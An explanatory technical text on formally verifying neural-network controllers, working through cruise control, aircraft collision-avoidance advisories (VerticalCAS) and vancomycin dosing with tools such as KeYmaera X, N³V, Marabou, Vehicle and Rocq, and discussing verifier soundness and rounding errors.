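Originally, a computer in the car evaluated such a formula for each action just before carrying it out. VerSAILLE instead checks the formula before the car drives, for every state in the invariant.

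To show that the envelope's proof carries over to the network, Teuber and colleagues must first express the network in dL. They describe a program, the network's nondeterministic mirror, that assigns any value to a and then discards every run in which a differs from the network's output f(s). The mirror therefore behaves exactly like the network. It gives the statement "the loop with this network is safe" a precise meaning in the logic, but nobody has to load it into KeYmaera X.

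By step 3, the network's action in any state of Inv satisfies Monitor, so the envelope allows that action. The KeYmaera X proof covers every action the envelope allows, so it covers the network too.

Monitor is therefore a state-action bridge, although Teuber and colleagues don't use that term. The first two steps give the environment condition, and step 3 checks the network condition. The bridge contains the gap, its rate of change, the acceleration and the constants A, B and T, but nothing from the network, so only step 3 has to run again after retraining.

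The network does not have to resemble the envelope. Teuber and colleagues prove their theorem for a wide class of networks, including those with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, but their verifier, N³V, handles only ReLU networks. Unlike most verifiers of its time, N³V accepts formulas with products and squares, such as Monitor. It does this with an algorithm called Mosaic, described in the aircraft example.

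### When an envelope is too strict

A bridge derived from the physics can reject a safe network. Suppose the proved envelope for cruise control were a simpler one that offers only full braking and coasting. At a gap of 5 metres and a closing speed of 25, it would allow only full braking, at −100. A network that brakes at −60 would fail the check, although −60 is well inside the safe range. Proving a more permissive envelope would fix this, and would require new work in KeYmaera X but no change to the network.

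The full envelope does not have this problem. With the strict invariant, it allows every available acceleration that keeps the reserve positive until the next decision, so it coincides with the weakest bridge within the invariant and the limits on a. An acceleration it rules out can use up the reserve while the cars are still closing in, and then even full braking cannot prevent contact. A network that fails the check can therefore crash in the model if the next decision comes as late as the model allows.

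Some false alarms remain because Teuber and colleagues use the invariant itself as the start condition, so a run may begin in any state with a positive reserve. If a real car activates cruise control only at moderate closing speeds, a bad decision at 25 metres per second and a gap of 5 metres may never occur in practice. Removing these false alarms requires a smaller invariant, which needs an envelope strict enough to keep the car inside it.

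### Cruise-control networks under test

Teuber and colleagues trained two networks by reinforcement learning, one with two layers of 64 neurons and one with four such layers. They checked gaps from 0 to 100 and rates of change from −200 to 200, on an ordinary laptop processor. The table gives times for the setting they use in most of their analysis. With other settings, the times ranged from 53 to 300 seconds.

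| Network | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 64 neurons | 47 s | none stated |
| 4 × 64 neurons | 87 s | unsafe |
| 4 × 64 neurons, retrained | 124 s | safe except very close to the front car |

The larger network produced an unsafe acceleration for about 3 percent of its inputs. N³V lists every region that contains a counterexample. Teuber and colleagues sampled starting states from these regions and found a run that ends in a crash. The cause was an unsafe acceleration near a gap of 5 and a rate of −25, the state in the worked example.

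Teuber and colleagues also used the list of unsafe regions to repair the network. They trained it further, starting about 13 percent of the training runs inside those regions, and repeated the procedure once. N³V then certified the network everywhere except where the gap was at most 0.08 and the rate was between −2 and 0.1. This region is less than 0.001 percent of the range they checked. In it, the gap can shrink and grow again within a single control interval, as in the 3-centimetre example. They suggest using an emergency-braking controller there. The proof can cover the network combined with this controller because full braking always satisfies Monitor.

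The invariant sets no upper limit on the gap, but the network was trained and checked only for gaps up to 100. Teuber and colleagues therefore add a test to the physics that discards any run leaving this range. The proof covers a trip of any length, provided the gap never exceeds 100. If the follower drops further back and then returns, the guarantee applies again only if it re-enters the range with a positive reserve, which at a gap of 100 means a closing speed below about 141.

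### Other tools on the same problem

For comparison, Teuber and colleagues ran four reachability tools on a tiny part of the same state space, with 4 to 12 configurations of each.

| Tool | Share of states | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 0.009% | 711 s | safe for 0.1 s |
| JuliaReach | 0.009% | none given | unknown |
| CORA | 0.009% | none given | unknown |
| POLAR | 0.009% | none given | unknown |
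| N³V | 100% | 124 s | safe for all time |

The best result from a reachability tool covers one control interval. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the 124 seconds are for the retrained network, while the reachability runs are described as using the original one. The 100 percent figure also excludes the small region near contact. These details hardly affect a difference this large, but the difference is partly due to N³V not having to analyse the motion of the cars, which the KeYmaera X proof already covers.

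Teuber and colleagues also tried to prove inductiveness with NNV directly, by showing that no run leads out of the invariant. NNV can't represent the curved edge 2Bp = v², so they had to approximate the invariant with straight-sided pieces. Pieces that reach beyond the edge contain states from which a crash is unavoidable, so the proof fails for every network. Pieces that stay inside leave out the states closest to the edge, where a wrong decision matters most. With one choice of pieces, NNV "verified" the original network for gaps between 2 and 3, although N³V had found real counterexamples there.

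General solvers did no better, even with the physics removed. Teuber and colleagues gave six of them only the network condition, for both the original and the retrained network. Z3 and a variant of it returned "unknown" after 8 to 43 minutes. dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT reached the 12-hour limit, and Mathematica ran out of memory. Separating the network from the physics was therefore not enough without a verifier built for networks.

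### A front car that brakes

The front car in this example never changes its speed. When both cars travel at the same speed, v = 0, so the invariant allows any positive gap between them, even a centimetre at motorway speed. The proof is correct for this model, but it does not cover a real front car, which may brake.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, apply VerSAILLE to a highway model in which it can. Let x₁ and v₁ be the position and speed of the controlled car, and x₂ and v₂ those of the car in front. The starting condition for their safety proof is

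x₁ + v₁²/(2B_min) + L ≤ x₂ + v₂²/(2B_max).

Here L is the minimum distance between the two positions. The controlled car can always brake at B_min, and the front car can brake at up to B_max. The condition requires that the controlled car can stop behind the point where the front car would stop in the worst case. If both drive at 30 metres per second, with B_min = 5 and B_max = 8, they need a gap of almost 34 metres in addition to L.

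Prebet and colleagues tested a network with two layers of 256 neurons that chooses whether a car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates. The car never crashed in 1,000 simulations. N³V then analyzed the two-car case for 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions with counterexamples. Sampling from these regions produced 538 actual crashes. The network had learned to drive in a simulator where the other cars follow a model designed for studying congestion and rarely or never brake, whereas the specification allows the front car to brake hard.

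Teuber and colleagues got a similar result with a network that steers an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship flew 30,000 steps without a crash, yet N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the network's input space. The dangerous sequences of gusts were possible in the model but extremely rare in the random wind of the test flights.

Prebet and colleagues also compared two ways of using the same formula while the car is driving. Monitoring replaces an unsafe action with one from a verified backup controller, which lowered the average reward in their simulations from 17.63 to 16.72. Shielding removes unsafe actions before the network chooses and left the reward at 17.63. Both can make a network that fails verification usable, but they require a computation at every decision, and only verification shows before deployment that the network itself is safe.

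All three uses depend on the model of the physics. In the highway simulator, the command to go faster raised a target speed, and the car braked if it was already driving faster than the target. The specification described the command as an acceleration, so Prebet and colleagues had to change the simulator's configuration and retrain the networks. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes how ModelPlex can also produce checks that compare the measured motion with the physics model while the system runs.

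Another gap is that the proof treats the network as a function on exact real numbers, while a computer rounds. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses this by modelling the control loop as a game in which the controller chooses actions and an opponent adds small errors to sensing, actuation and computation. An envelope that is safe in this game leaves a margin for those errors.

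## Airborne collision avoidance: when the bridge is nonlinear

For cruise control, the bridge derived from the physics had a few squares and products over two state variables. When Teuber and colleagues applied the same method, VerSAILLE, to aircraft collision avoidance, the condition for the network verifier to check contained up to 112 distinct inequalities, some of them polynomial, nested up to nine levels deep. The Mosaic algorithm lets their verifier, N³V, check such a condition.

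### Two aircraft and nine advisories

Commercial aircraft carry a collision avoidance system that tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing a new one, ACAS X, which looks up its advice in a large precomputed table of scores. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) explains that near-collisions get large negative scores and alerts get small ones, so the system disturbs the pilot only when the risk justifies it. The table needs a lot of memory, so researchers have trained neural networks to replace it. Katz and colleagues report that the networks need a thousandth of the storage and perform about as well in simulation.

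The benchmark is a simplified, open-source imitation called VerticalCAS, which Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, describe in detail. It involves two aircraft, the ownship, which carries the system, and the intruder. The state has five parts:

- h, the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship
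- v, the ownship's climb rate
- the intruder's climb rate
- τ, the time until the horizontal distance falls below 500 feet
- the previous advisory

A near mid-air collision occurs when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

The system has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, each with six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs. The network in use takes the other four parts of the state as input and outputs a score for every advisory. The system then issues the advisory with the highest score. Each advisory sets a range of climb rates and the minimum acceleration, given here as a fraction of gravity, with which the pilot must move towards that range.

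| Advisory | Climb rate (feet per minute) | Minimum acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of Conflict | any | none |
| Do Not Climb | 0 or less | g/4 |
| Do Not Descend | 0 or more | g/4 |
| Descend 1500 | −1,500 or less | g/4 |
| Climb 1500 | 1,500 or more | g/4 |
| Strengthen Descent 1500 | −1,500 or less | g/3 |
| Strengthen Climb 1500 | 1,500 or more | g/3 |
| Strengthen Descent 2500 | −2,500 or less | g/3 |
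| Strengthen Climb 2500 | 2,500 or more | g/3 |

A separate benchmark uses 45 networks that output turn instructions for an aircraft. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examines these networks, and the results below don't apply to them.

### When an advisory is safe

Teuber and colleagues took their control envelope from *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), which had proved it safe in a system without a neural network. The envelope permits a new advisory only if the pilot could follow it indefinitely without a near-collision.

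The formula starts from the path of a pilot who does only what the advisory requires. Suppose the advisory is to climb at a rate of at least u, the ownship's present rate v is lower, and the required acceleration is a. After t seconds the ownship has gained

- vt + ½at², as long as t < (u − v)/a, and
- ut − (u − v)²/(2a) from then on.

The path is a parabola until the ownship reaches the required rate and a straight line afterwards. The pilot may climb faster than this, so the advisory guarantees safety only for an intruder below the path. If the intruder flies level, it must be more than 100 feet below the path whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

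Suppose two aircraft are in level flight at the same altitude when the system issues Climb 1500. Accelerating at g/4, or about 8 feet per second squared, the ownship reaches the required 25 feet per second after about 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. From then on, its total gain after t seconds is 25t − 39 feet, which is 86 feet at 5 seconds and 111 feet at 6. The envelope therefore permits the advisory if τ is 6 seconds, but not if it is 5.

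The formula contains polynomials because v and τ are both variables and it includes their squares and their product. It has nested cases because the aircraft may meet on the parabola or on the straight part of the path, and because the ownship may already satisfy the advisory. A descending ownship told to climb also keeps sinking at first, so the lowest point of its path matters too. Descent advisories need the mirror image of these cases. The networks don't receive the horizontal closing speed, which determines how long the aircraft stay within 500 feet of each other. Julian and colleagues therefore assume the worst case for their own safe regions, in which the intruder never moves away again.

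Prebet and Platzer (2026) distinguish two versions of the safe-region formula in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*. The implicit version covers all future times, so its meaning is clear and its safety proof is simpler. The explicit version replaces "for all times" with cases, so a computer can evaluate it quickly. The two agree only under certain assumptions, such as non-negative constants. Transferring the safety proof from one to the other originally took over 200 proof commands in KeYmaera X. Prebet and Platzer reduced this to 16 with a technique that replaces one part of a verified program and reproves only what the change affects.

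### What the usual verifiers accept

Most network verifiers require a query to describe the inputs with linear inequalities joined by "and", and the unsafe outputs with a list of alternatives, each also made of linear inequalities joined by "and". The aircraft condition doesn't fit this form because it contains polynomials and mixes "and" with "or" at many levels.

Julian and colleagues converted the problem into linear queries by hand. Their safe regions differ slightly from the envelope above but have the same kind of curved edges. They replaced each curve with line segments, placed so that the forbidden region could only grow, and divided the ownship's climb rate into 100 ranges. This produced 42,032 queries for Reluplex, an early network verifier, which ran for 11 hours on nine threads and found 3,957 counterexamples.

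A counterexample found this way may be false, because it may lie in the area that the line segments added to the forbidden region. Reluplex also returns only one point per query, which doesn't show how far the problem extends.

### Mosaic step by step

Mosaic automates the conversion and then removes the false counterexamples. A small part of the aircraft problem is enough to show how. Suppose the ownship is climbing at v feet per second, with v between 0 and 40, and the intruder flies level above it. The system issues Do Not Climb, and the aircraft meet only after the ownship has levelled off. With a deceleration of 8 feet per second squared, the ownship still gains v²/16 feet. The advisory is therefore safe exactly when

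h > 100 + v²/16.

The verifier has to find every state in which Do Not Climb gets the highest score although h ≤ 100 + v²/16.

**Linear approximation.** Mosaic first encloses each polynomial between linear bounds. For speeds from 0 to 40, a line that touches the curve at 20 and a line that joins its two ends give

2.5v − 25 ≤ v²/16 ≤ 2.5v.

If h ≤ 75 + 2.5v, the advisory is unsafe. If h > 100 + 2.5v, it is safe. In the 25-foot-high strip between these lines, the linear bounds don't determine whether the advisory is safe. Mosaic adds the bounds to the query as implications and keeps the original polynomial, so the new query has the same solutions as the old one.

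**Division into simple queries.** The straight lines divide the input space into non-overlapping tiles. A SAT solver, which searches for consistent combinations of true-or-false statements, lists the combinations of linear input conditions. An SMT solver then discards those that no real numbers satisfy. For each tile, Mosaic collects all the unsafe outputs into one list of alternatives, producing a query that network verifiers accept. In the example, the certainly unsafe tile and the strip each need one query, and the third tile needs none.

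Collecting the unsafe alternatives for a tile into one query saves work because the verifier computes the network's possible outputs for the whole tile, and would otherwise repeat that computation for each alternative. Teuber and colleagues estimate that multiplying out all the "and"s and "or"s could produce up to 39 trillion combinations for the network used after Strengthen Descent 2500. Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries.

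N³V drops the polynomials from each query and passes the resulting linear query to an existing verifier, nnenum. Each counterexample nnenum finds determines which of the network's neurons are on and which are off. All inputs in the tile with the same pattern form a region with flat sides, and inside it the network is a single linear formula. nnenum returns the whole region with its formula, and continues until it has listed every region that contains a counterexample to the linear query.

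An SMT solver then checks each region exactly, using the original polynomials. The network is linear within each region, so the solver needs only that region's formula, and the number of variables is at most the number of network inputs, however many neurons the network has. Suppose nnenum reports two regions in the strip.

| Speed v | Altitude h | True limit, 100 + v²/16 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
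| 18 to 22 | 135 to 140 | at most 130.25 | false alarm |
| 4 to 6 | 95 to 100 | at least 101 | real counterexample |

Mosaic discards the first region and reports the second.

### Why the answer is exact

The method is sound, meaning it never misses a real counterexample. The linear approximations leave the solutions of the query unchanged, and the tiles together cover all of them. Leaving out the polynomials can only add apparent counterexamples, and the enumeration lists every region that contains one. If the final check rejects all these regions, the network satisfies the bridge everywhere in the range examined.

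It is also complete, because a region remains after the final check only if it contains a real counterexample. In theory, the procedure always ends, unlike the splitting algorithm for the maze, which may run forever. It ends because a network has only finitely many patterns of on and off neurons, and an algorithm can decide any question about polynomials over the real numbers.

This method requires a piecewise-linear network. A network with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid generally has no regions where it is linear, so the final check would have to include the whole network again. The worst-case amount of computation is also prohibitive, growing exponentially with the number of neurons and doubly exponentially with the number of inputs. The aircraft networks suit the method because they have only four inputs, though they have 270 neurons.

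### Results for each previous advisory

Teuber and colleagues checked the networks in scenarios where the intruder flies level. The checks covered relative altitudes of up to 8,000 feet in either direction, ownship climb or descent rates of up to 100 feet per second, and τ between 6 and 40 seconds.

| Previous advisory | Result | Queries | Counterexample regions | First found after | Total time |
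|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Climb | safe | 1,700 | none | – | 21 min |
| Do Not Descend | safe | 1,800 | none | – | 17 min |
| Descend 1500 | unsafe | 12,500 | 49,428 | 2 min | 5.5 h |
| Climb 1500 | unsafe | 13,100 | 34,658 | 5 min | 5.2 h |
| Strengthen Descent 1500 | unsafe | 18,600 | 5,360 | 58 min | 4.1 h |
| Strengthen Climb 1500 | unsafe | 21,800 | 11,323 | 22 min | 4.9 h |
| Strengthen Descent 2500 | unsafe | 19,000 | 5,259 | 83 min | 3.7 h |
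| Strengthen Climb 2500 | unsafe | 18,600 | 7,846 | 32 min | 4.5 h |

A network is safe if, starting from any state in the invariant, its advisories never lead to a near-collision, however long the system runs. Proving Do Not Climb safe required the exact final check, because the linear approximation alone produced false counterexamples and would have left the network undecided.

The two proofs don't show that the system as a whole is safe. The network for Do Not Climb may issue Descend 1500, and the next decision then comes from the network for Descend 1500, which failed verification. Teuber and colleagues also report no result for the Clear of Conflict network, which issues the first alert in an encounter that begins without one, as encounters normally do.

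They also ignore Clear of Conflict as an output, as Jeannin and colleagues had done, so the proofs don't cover a network that fails to warn the pilot when it should. This is a serious omission, because 2,605 of the 3,957 counterexamples in the study by Julian and colleagues were Clear of Conflict advisories. N³V also didn't check new advisories in the last six seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. For that period VerticalCAS uses the advice for τ = 6, because the table tends to advise Clear of Conflict when a near-collision is imminent and unavoidable.

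For intruders that climb or descend, Teuber and colleagues searched only part of the state space and found counterexamples even for the two networks that are safe in level flight. They note that *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had earlier proved such networks safe in special cases, while Julian and colleagues had found unsafe advisories in others.

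### Leaving the envelope and causing a collision

Together, the six failed networks have 113,874 counterexample regions. In each region, the network issues an advisory that the envelope forbids, but this doesn't necessarily lead to a near-collision. The envelope assumes that the pilot follows the advisory indefinitely and does no more than it requires. In practice, the pilot may respond more strongly, or the system may correct itself at the next decision.

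Julian and colleagues account for later corrections by calling an advisory safeable if the pilot can follow it until the next decision and still avoid the intruder by then following the strongest climb or the strongest descent the system can issue at that point. An advisory can be safeable without being safe. If the system always chooses a safeable advisory, an encounter that begins in a safeable state never becomes a near-collision.

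The number of regions is also a poor measure of danger, because it depends on how finely the network's neurons divide the state space. The network for Descend 1500 has nine times as many regions as the one for Strengthen Descent 2500, but its regions may be much smaller. Teuber and colleagues don't report their volumes.

To find out whether the violations can be dangerous, they traced individual encounters. For each of the six failed networks, they show at least one encounter that ends in a near-collision. In one of these, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advised a strengthened descent, and the near-collision followed 6 seconds later.

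An invented example shows why such a reversal is dangerous. Suppose the ownship is 80 feet above an intruder in level flight, is climbing at 25 feet per second, and will pass the intruder in 6 seconds. If it keeps climbing, it passes 230 feet above the intruder. At an acceleration of g/3, switching to an equally fast descent takes about 4.7 seconds and returns the ownship to its starting altitude. It sinks about 34 feet in the remaining time, so it passes only 46 feet above the intruder. In five of the six level-flight examples that Teuber and colleagues show, the network reverses the direction of the previous advisory.

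Some violations are almost impossible to train away. Julian and colleagues found places where the safeable regions for Climb 1500 and Descend 1500 meet at a single point and no other advisory is safeable nearby. To avoid every counterexample, the network would have to switch between the two advisories at exactly that point, but a network that only approximates a table will miss it slightly. They suggested checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable, which leaves the network room to switch, but they had not yet established what such a check would guarantee.

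The check can also fail because the table itself contains unsafe advice. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues compared their safety theorem with the then-current version of ACAS X, before any network was involved, and found cases where the system's advice conflicted with the theorem. A network that reproduced such a table perfectly would still fail the check. Retraining it on the same table wouldn't help, so engineers would have to correct the table first.

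Where the table's advice is sound, the list of counterexample regions can guide retraining, as it did for cruise control. Researchers also still test certification methods on these networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes a safety-by-design solution for certifying neural networks and applies it to VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart, which issues turn advisories.

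## Vancomycin dosing: a bridge found by hand and a proof checked by machine

In the aircraft example, the physics led to a bridge containing polynomials, and checking it took a special algorithm. The physics of a drug in the blood involves exponential functions, which most network verifiers can't handle, but the bridge can still be a single linear inequality. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) derives such a bridge for a neural network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe bacterial infections. Too little of the drug lets the infection persist, and too much can damage the kidneys.

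Every 12 hours, the network takes in the concentration of the drug in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 ReLUs. The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit L. Sirman and colleagues worked out their bridge by hand, whereas VerSAILLE derives its bridge from a control envelope by logical simplification. They then proved that their bridge is sufficient in Rocq, a general-purpose proof assistant formerly called Coq.

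### One dose and many

The one-compartment model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume V. A swallowed dose D starts in the gut, which passes it into the blood at an absorption rate kₐ. The body removes the drug from the blood at an elimination rate kₑ. After t hours, the dose contributes this concentration:

C(D, t) = (D/V) · kₐ/(kₐ − kₑ) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

The curve rises while absorption is faster than elimination and falls afterwards. Setting its derivative to zero gives the time of the peak, ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ). With an absorption rate of 1 per hour and an elimination rate of 0.1 per hour, the contribution peaks at 0.774 · D/V after 2.56 hours and has fallen to 0.335 · D/V by 12 hours.

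For several doses, Sirman and colleagues add up the curves, each starting at the time of its dose. In this model the sum is exact, because elimination is proportional to concentration, so the equations are linear and the sum of two solutions is also a solution. Sirman and colleagues instead call it an overestimate, arguing that the body eliminates the drug faster when the total concentration is higher.

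### Deriving the bridge

Suppose the concentration is c when the network chooses a dose D. The new dose will add at most 0.774 · D/V. If the drug already in the body can only decline from now on, it will contribute at most c. The total therefore stays within the limit if

D ≥ 0 ∧ c + 0.774 · D/V ≤ L.

This is a state-action bridge, and it is linear in both c and D. The exponentials affect only the number 0.774, which is constant for each patient. Marabou, the network verifier that Sirman and colleagues use, accepts linear conditions that combine a network's inputs with its outputs.

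Suppose the volume is 50 litres and the limit is 20 milligrams per litre, the level above which *Experience of Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring in Two Multidisciplinary Hospitals in Latvia* warns of possible toxicity. At a concentration of 10 milligrams per litre, the bridge permits any dose up to 646 milligrams.

The assumption that the older drug can only decline requires the interval between doses to be at least as long as the time to the peak. If doses came every hour, the bridge would permit a first dose of 1,292 milligrams, which would bring the concentration to a peak of exactly 20. After one hour, the concentration would be only 15.4, so the bridge would permit another 296 milligrams. But the concentration from the first dose would still be rising, and the two doses together would bring the total above 24.

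The inductive invariant therefore has two parts: the concentration is at most L, and every earlier dose is past its peak. The first part alone would not be inductive, because the concentration in the blood doesn't show how much drug is still in the gut. The timing rule guarantees the second part regardless of the network's output.

This bridge is stronger than necessary. It adds the concentration at the time of dosing to a peak that comes 2.56 hours later, when the concentration left from earlier doses has fallen by almost a quarter. The dose of 646 milligrams would take the concentration to about 18, not 20. The weakest bridge would permit larger doses, but it contains powers and logarithms of the dose and the concentration, so Sirman and colleagues use a stronger condition that Marabou can check.

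### The induction over doses

The theorem in Rocq states that the concentration from the doses never exceeds L, for any number of doses, if the starting concentration is between 0 and L and the timing rule holds. The proof treats the network as an arbitrary function that satisfies the bridge and proceeds by induction on the number of doses:

1. For a single dose, the network reads a concentration c of at most L. The bridge ensures that c plus the peak of the dose is at most L, so the dose alone also stays within L.
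2. Now suppose the theorem holds for the first n doses. Until the patient takes the next one, nothing changes.
3. From then on, all n earlier doses are past their peaks. Their total is at most c′, its value at the moment of the new dose.
4. Since c′ is at most L, the bridge applies to it. It ensures that c′ plus the peak of the new dose is at most L, so the total stays within L at every later time.

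The formal statement leaves out the drug that was in the blood at the start. The network computes the first dose from the starting concentration, but the total that the theorem bounds includes only the doses. Suppose a patient starts at 15 milligrams per litre and takes the largest permitted dose, 323 milligrams. Twelve hours later the theorem's total is 2.2 milligrams per litre, while the blood contains 6.7, and in the theorem the network computes the next dose from the lower figure. Adding the term c · e^(−kₑt) to the total would fix this, and the same induction would work because the bridge already includes c.

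Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) describe the Rocq proof in more detail in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. The proof is about 1,200 lines long and relies on an existing library of real analysis. Before a dose starts, the formula for its concentration gives negative values, so the total uses the larger of that value and zero. This required a new result about the derivative of the maximum of two functions, which is now part of the library.

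### One specification for both provers

When Teuber and colleagues applied VerSAILLE, they combined the KeYmaera X proof with the network verifier's result by hand. Daggitt and colleagues point out that no program checked that the two matched. They connect the two with Vehicle, a language for writing properties of neural networks. The user writes the property once, and Vehicle translates it into queries for Marabou, a training objective that penalises violations, and a file for Rocq or one of three other proof assistants. Vehicle also converts between clinical units and the rescaled numbers that the network was trained on, where a mismatch could easily go unnoticed.

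Vehicle can't calculate exponentials, so the user supplies upper and lower bounds for each of the two exponentials in the peak formula, and Rocq proves that the bounds are correct. The bounds must be combined so that they never underestimate the peak. When absorption is faster than elimination, this requires the upper bound for e^(−kₑt) and the lower bound for e^(−kₐt). The prose of *Vancomycert* reverses the signs and recommends the opposite, but the code in its appendix is correct. With bounds rounded to two decimals, the correct choice gives a peak of 0.789 · D/V, above the true 0.774 · D/V, while the reversed choice gives 0.767 · D/V, which would allow doses that exceed the limit.

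The Rocq theorem holds for any distinct positive rates, but Marabou requires specific numbers, so it must be run again for a patient with different rates or a different volume. One run can cover a whole group if it uses the largest peak per milligram in the group, because a dose that is safe for the patient with that peak is safe for the others. Volume can't simply depend on the network's age and weight inputs, because the bridge would then divide the dose by an expression in those inputs and would no longer be linear.

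Daggitt and colleagues use Vehicle on a simpler problem too, a car on a straight road in a shifting crosswind. At each step, the network reads the car's measured distance from the centre line, x, and the previous measurement, y, and outputs a change a in the sideways velocity. The measurements can be off by 0.25, and the wind can shift by 1 per step. The bridge is

|a + 2x − y| < 1.25, whenever x and y are between −3.25 and 3.25.

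A short calculation shows why this works. If p and p′ are the last two true positions, the next one is 2p′ − p + a plus the shift in the wind. The bridge requires a to be close to y − 2x, which cancels 2p′ − p except for measurement errors. Those errors add at most 0.75, the bridge's tolerance adds less than 1.25, and the shift in the wind adds at most 1, so the next position is less than 3 from the centre. Its measurement is then within 3.25, so the bridge applies again. Daggitt and colleagues proved this loop safe for all time in all four proof assistants.

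### When the dose must be exactly zero

If the concentration is at the limit, the dosing bridge requires 0.774 · D/V ≤ 0, so the dose has to be exactly zero. This caused trouble with Marabou, which proves a property by searching for a counterexample. A counterexample to "at most L" is a value strictly greater than L, but Marabou accepts only non-strict inequalities. Searching for values of at least L instead would also count a total of exactly L as a violation. Sirman and colleagues call this substitution unsound, but it is safe here because its only possible error is rejecting a correct network.

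They rewrote the property with a strict inequality, whose counterexamples Marabou can express. But no network can keep the total strictly below L when the concentration is already L, so they had to split the property in two:

- If c is at most 99 percent of L, then c + 0.774 · D/V < L.
- If c is between 99 and 100 percent of L, then D < ε, where ε is a very small dose.

The requirement that doses not be negative also became strict, so every dose must now be positive. Sirman and colleagues ensure this by adding a small positive constant to the network's output.

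The network then never outputs exactly zero, so it breaks the original bridge at the limit. With the constants in the exported Rocq file, which omits units, the limit is 30, ε is 0.001 and the concentration could rise 0.00004 above the limit. This excess is medically insignificant but would invalidate the proof, so Sirman and colleagues count any dose below ε as zero. The theorem applies to a real device only if the device withholds such doses.

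A less strict bridge would avoid the problem, because even at the limit a small dose does no harm. At 20 milligrams per litre, a volume of 50 litres contains 1,000 milligrams of the drug, and the body removes it at 100 milligrams per hour. A dose of less than 100 milligrams enters the blood more slowly than that from the start, so the concentration falls. One could therefore use the bridge

D ≥ 0 ∧ (c + 0.774 · D/V < L ∨ (c ≤ L ∧ kₐD < kₑVc)).

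Both alternatives are linear, and at the limit they leave the network a range of about 100 milligrams instead of a single value. The second assumes that the gut has absorbed the earlier doses. After 12 hours, only 6 millionths of the last dose remain there, so a tiny safety margin would cover the remainder.

### What Rocq takes on trust

The file that Vehicle exports to Rocq declares the network as an unspecified function with five inputs and one output, and contains none of its weights. It states as axioms the properties that Marabou verified, so Rocq accepts them without proof. Rocq then checks every step from these axioms to the theorem.

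If Marabou's answer were wrong, Rocq would not detect the error. The axioms would not contradict each other, because some other function satisfies them. The theorem would be true of that function but not necessarily of the network in the device. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that an error in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could invalidate the proof.

Such an error occurred in a 2023 competition, when Marabou reported that it had verified every instance of one benchmark. The organisers later found the result unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount this case in *SoundnessBench* and explain why such errors are hard to detect. If one verifier reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the result is correct. They therefore trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that the usual quick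 searches miss. Any verifier that reports one of these instances as safe has a bug. The test exposed bugs in the verifiers Marabou, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists SoundnessBench among its benchmarks.

A more lasting remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but showing that none exists takes a long argument. Marabou can produce such proofs, but its built-in checker is a C++ program that uses rounded arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a checker for Marabou's proofs in the proof assistant Imandra, which uses exact arithmetic and can prove the checker itself correct. The proofs can be very large.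 In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) shortened them by 37 to 82 percent by removing unnecessary facts, though verification took 7 to 20 percent longer. Vehicle doesn't yet pass such proofs on to Rocq, and Sirman and colleagues list this as future work.

### Rounding errors

Even a fully checked proof normally ignores the computer's rounding errors, as the one for cruise control did. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that ignoring these errors makes verification unsound in practice. Jia and Rinard found inputs that refuted one verifier's claims and built networks that made another give wrong results.

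Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how serious the problem is when checking that image classifiers are robust, meaning that no small change to an image changes its classification. Murray used a formally verified program that calculates with exact fractions, so any false result had to come from rounding in the network itself. On three ordinarily trained networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, false results occurred only for changes to the image of at most about two millionths. A search found none for changes of the usual size, between 0.141 and 0.3.

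Murray then altered a classifier of handwritten digits by adding a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and having the next layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a large number to a small one loses the small one's last digits, so the rounding errors became about a million times larger. The altered network was still 98.33 percent accurate, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but 24 of those certificates were demonstrably false. For a network that classifies colour photographs, the same change made at least 7.9 percent of the certificates false.

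Rounding is therefore unlikely to matter for a dosing network trained in the ordinary way, but the existing proof doesn't rule out a problem. Murray calculates how far rounding can move the network's outputs and requires that much extra margin. The mathematics is proved in Rocq, but the program that applies it is not. The equivalent for the dosing bridge would be to lower L by the largest increase in concentration that rounding could cause.

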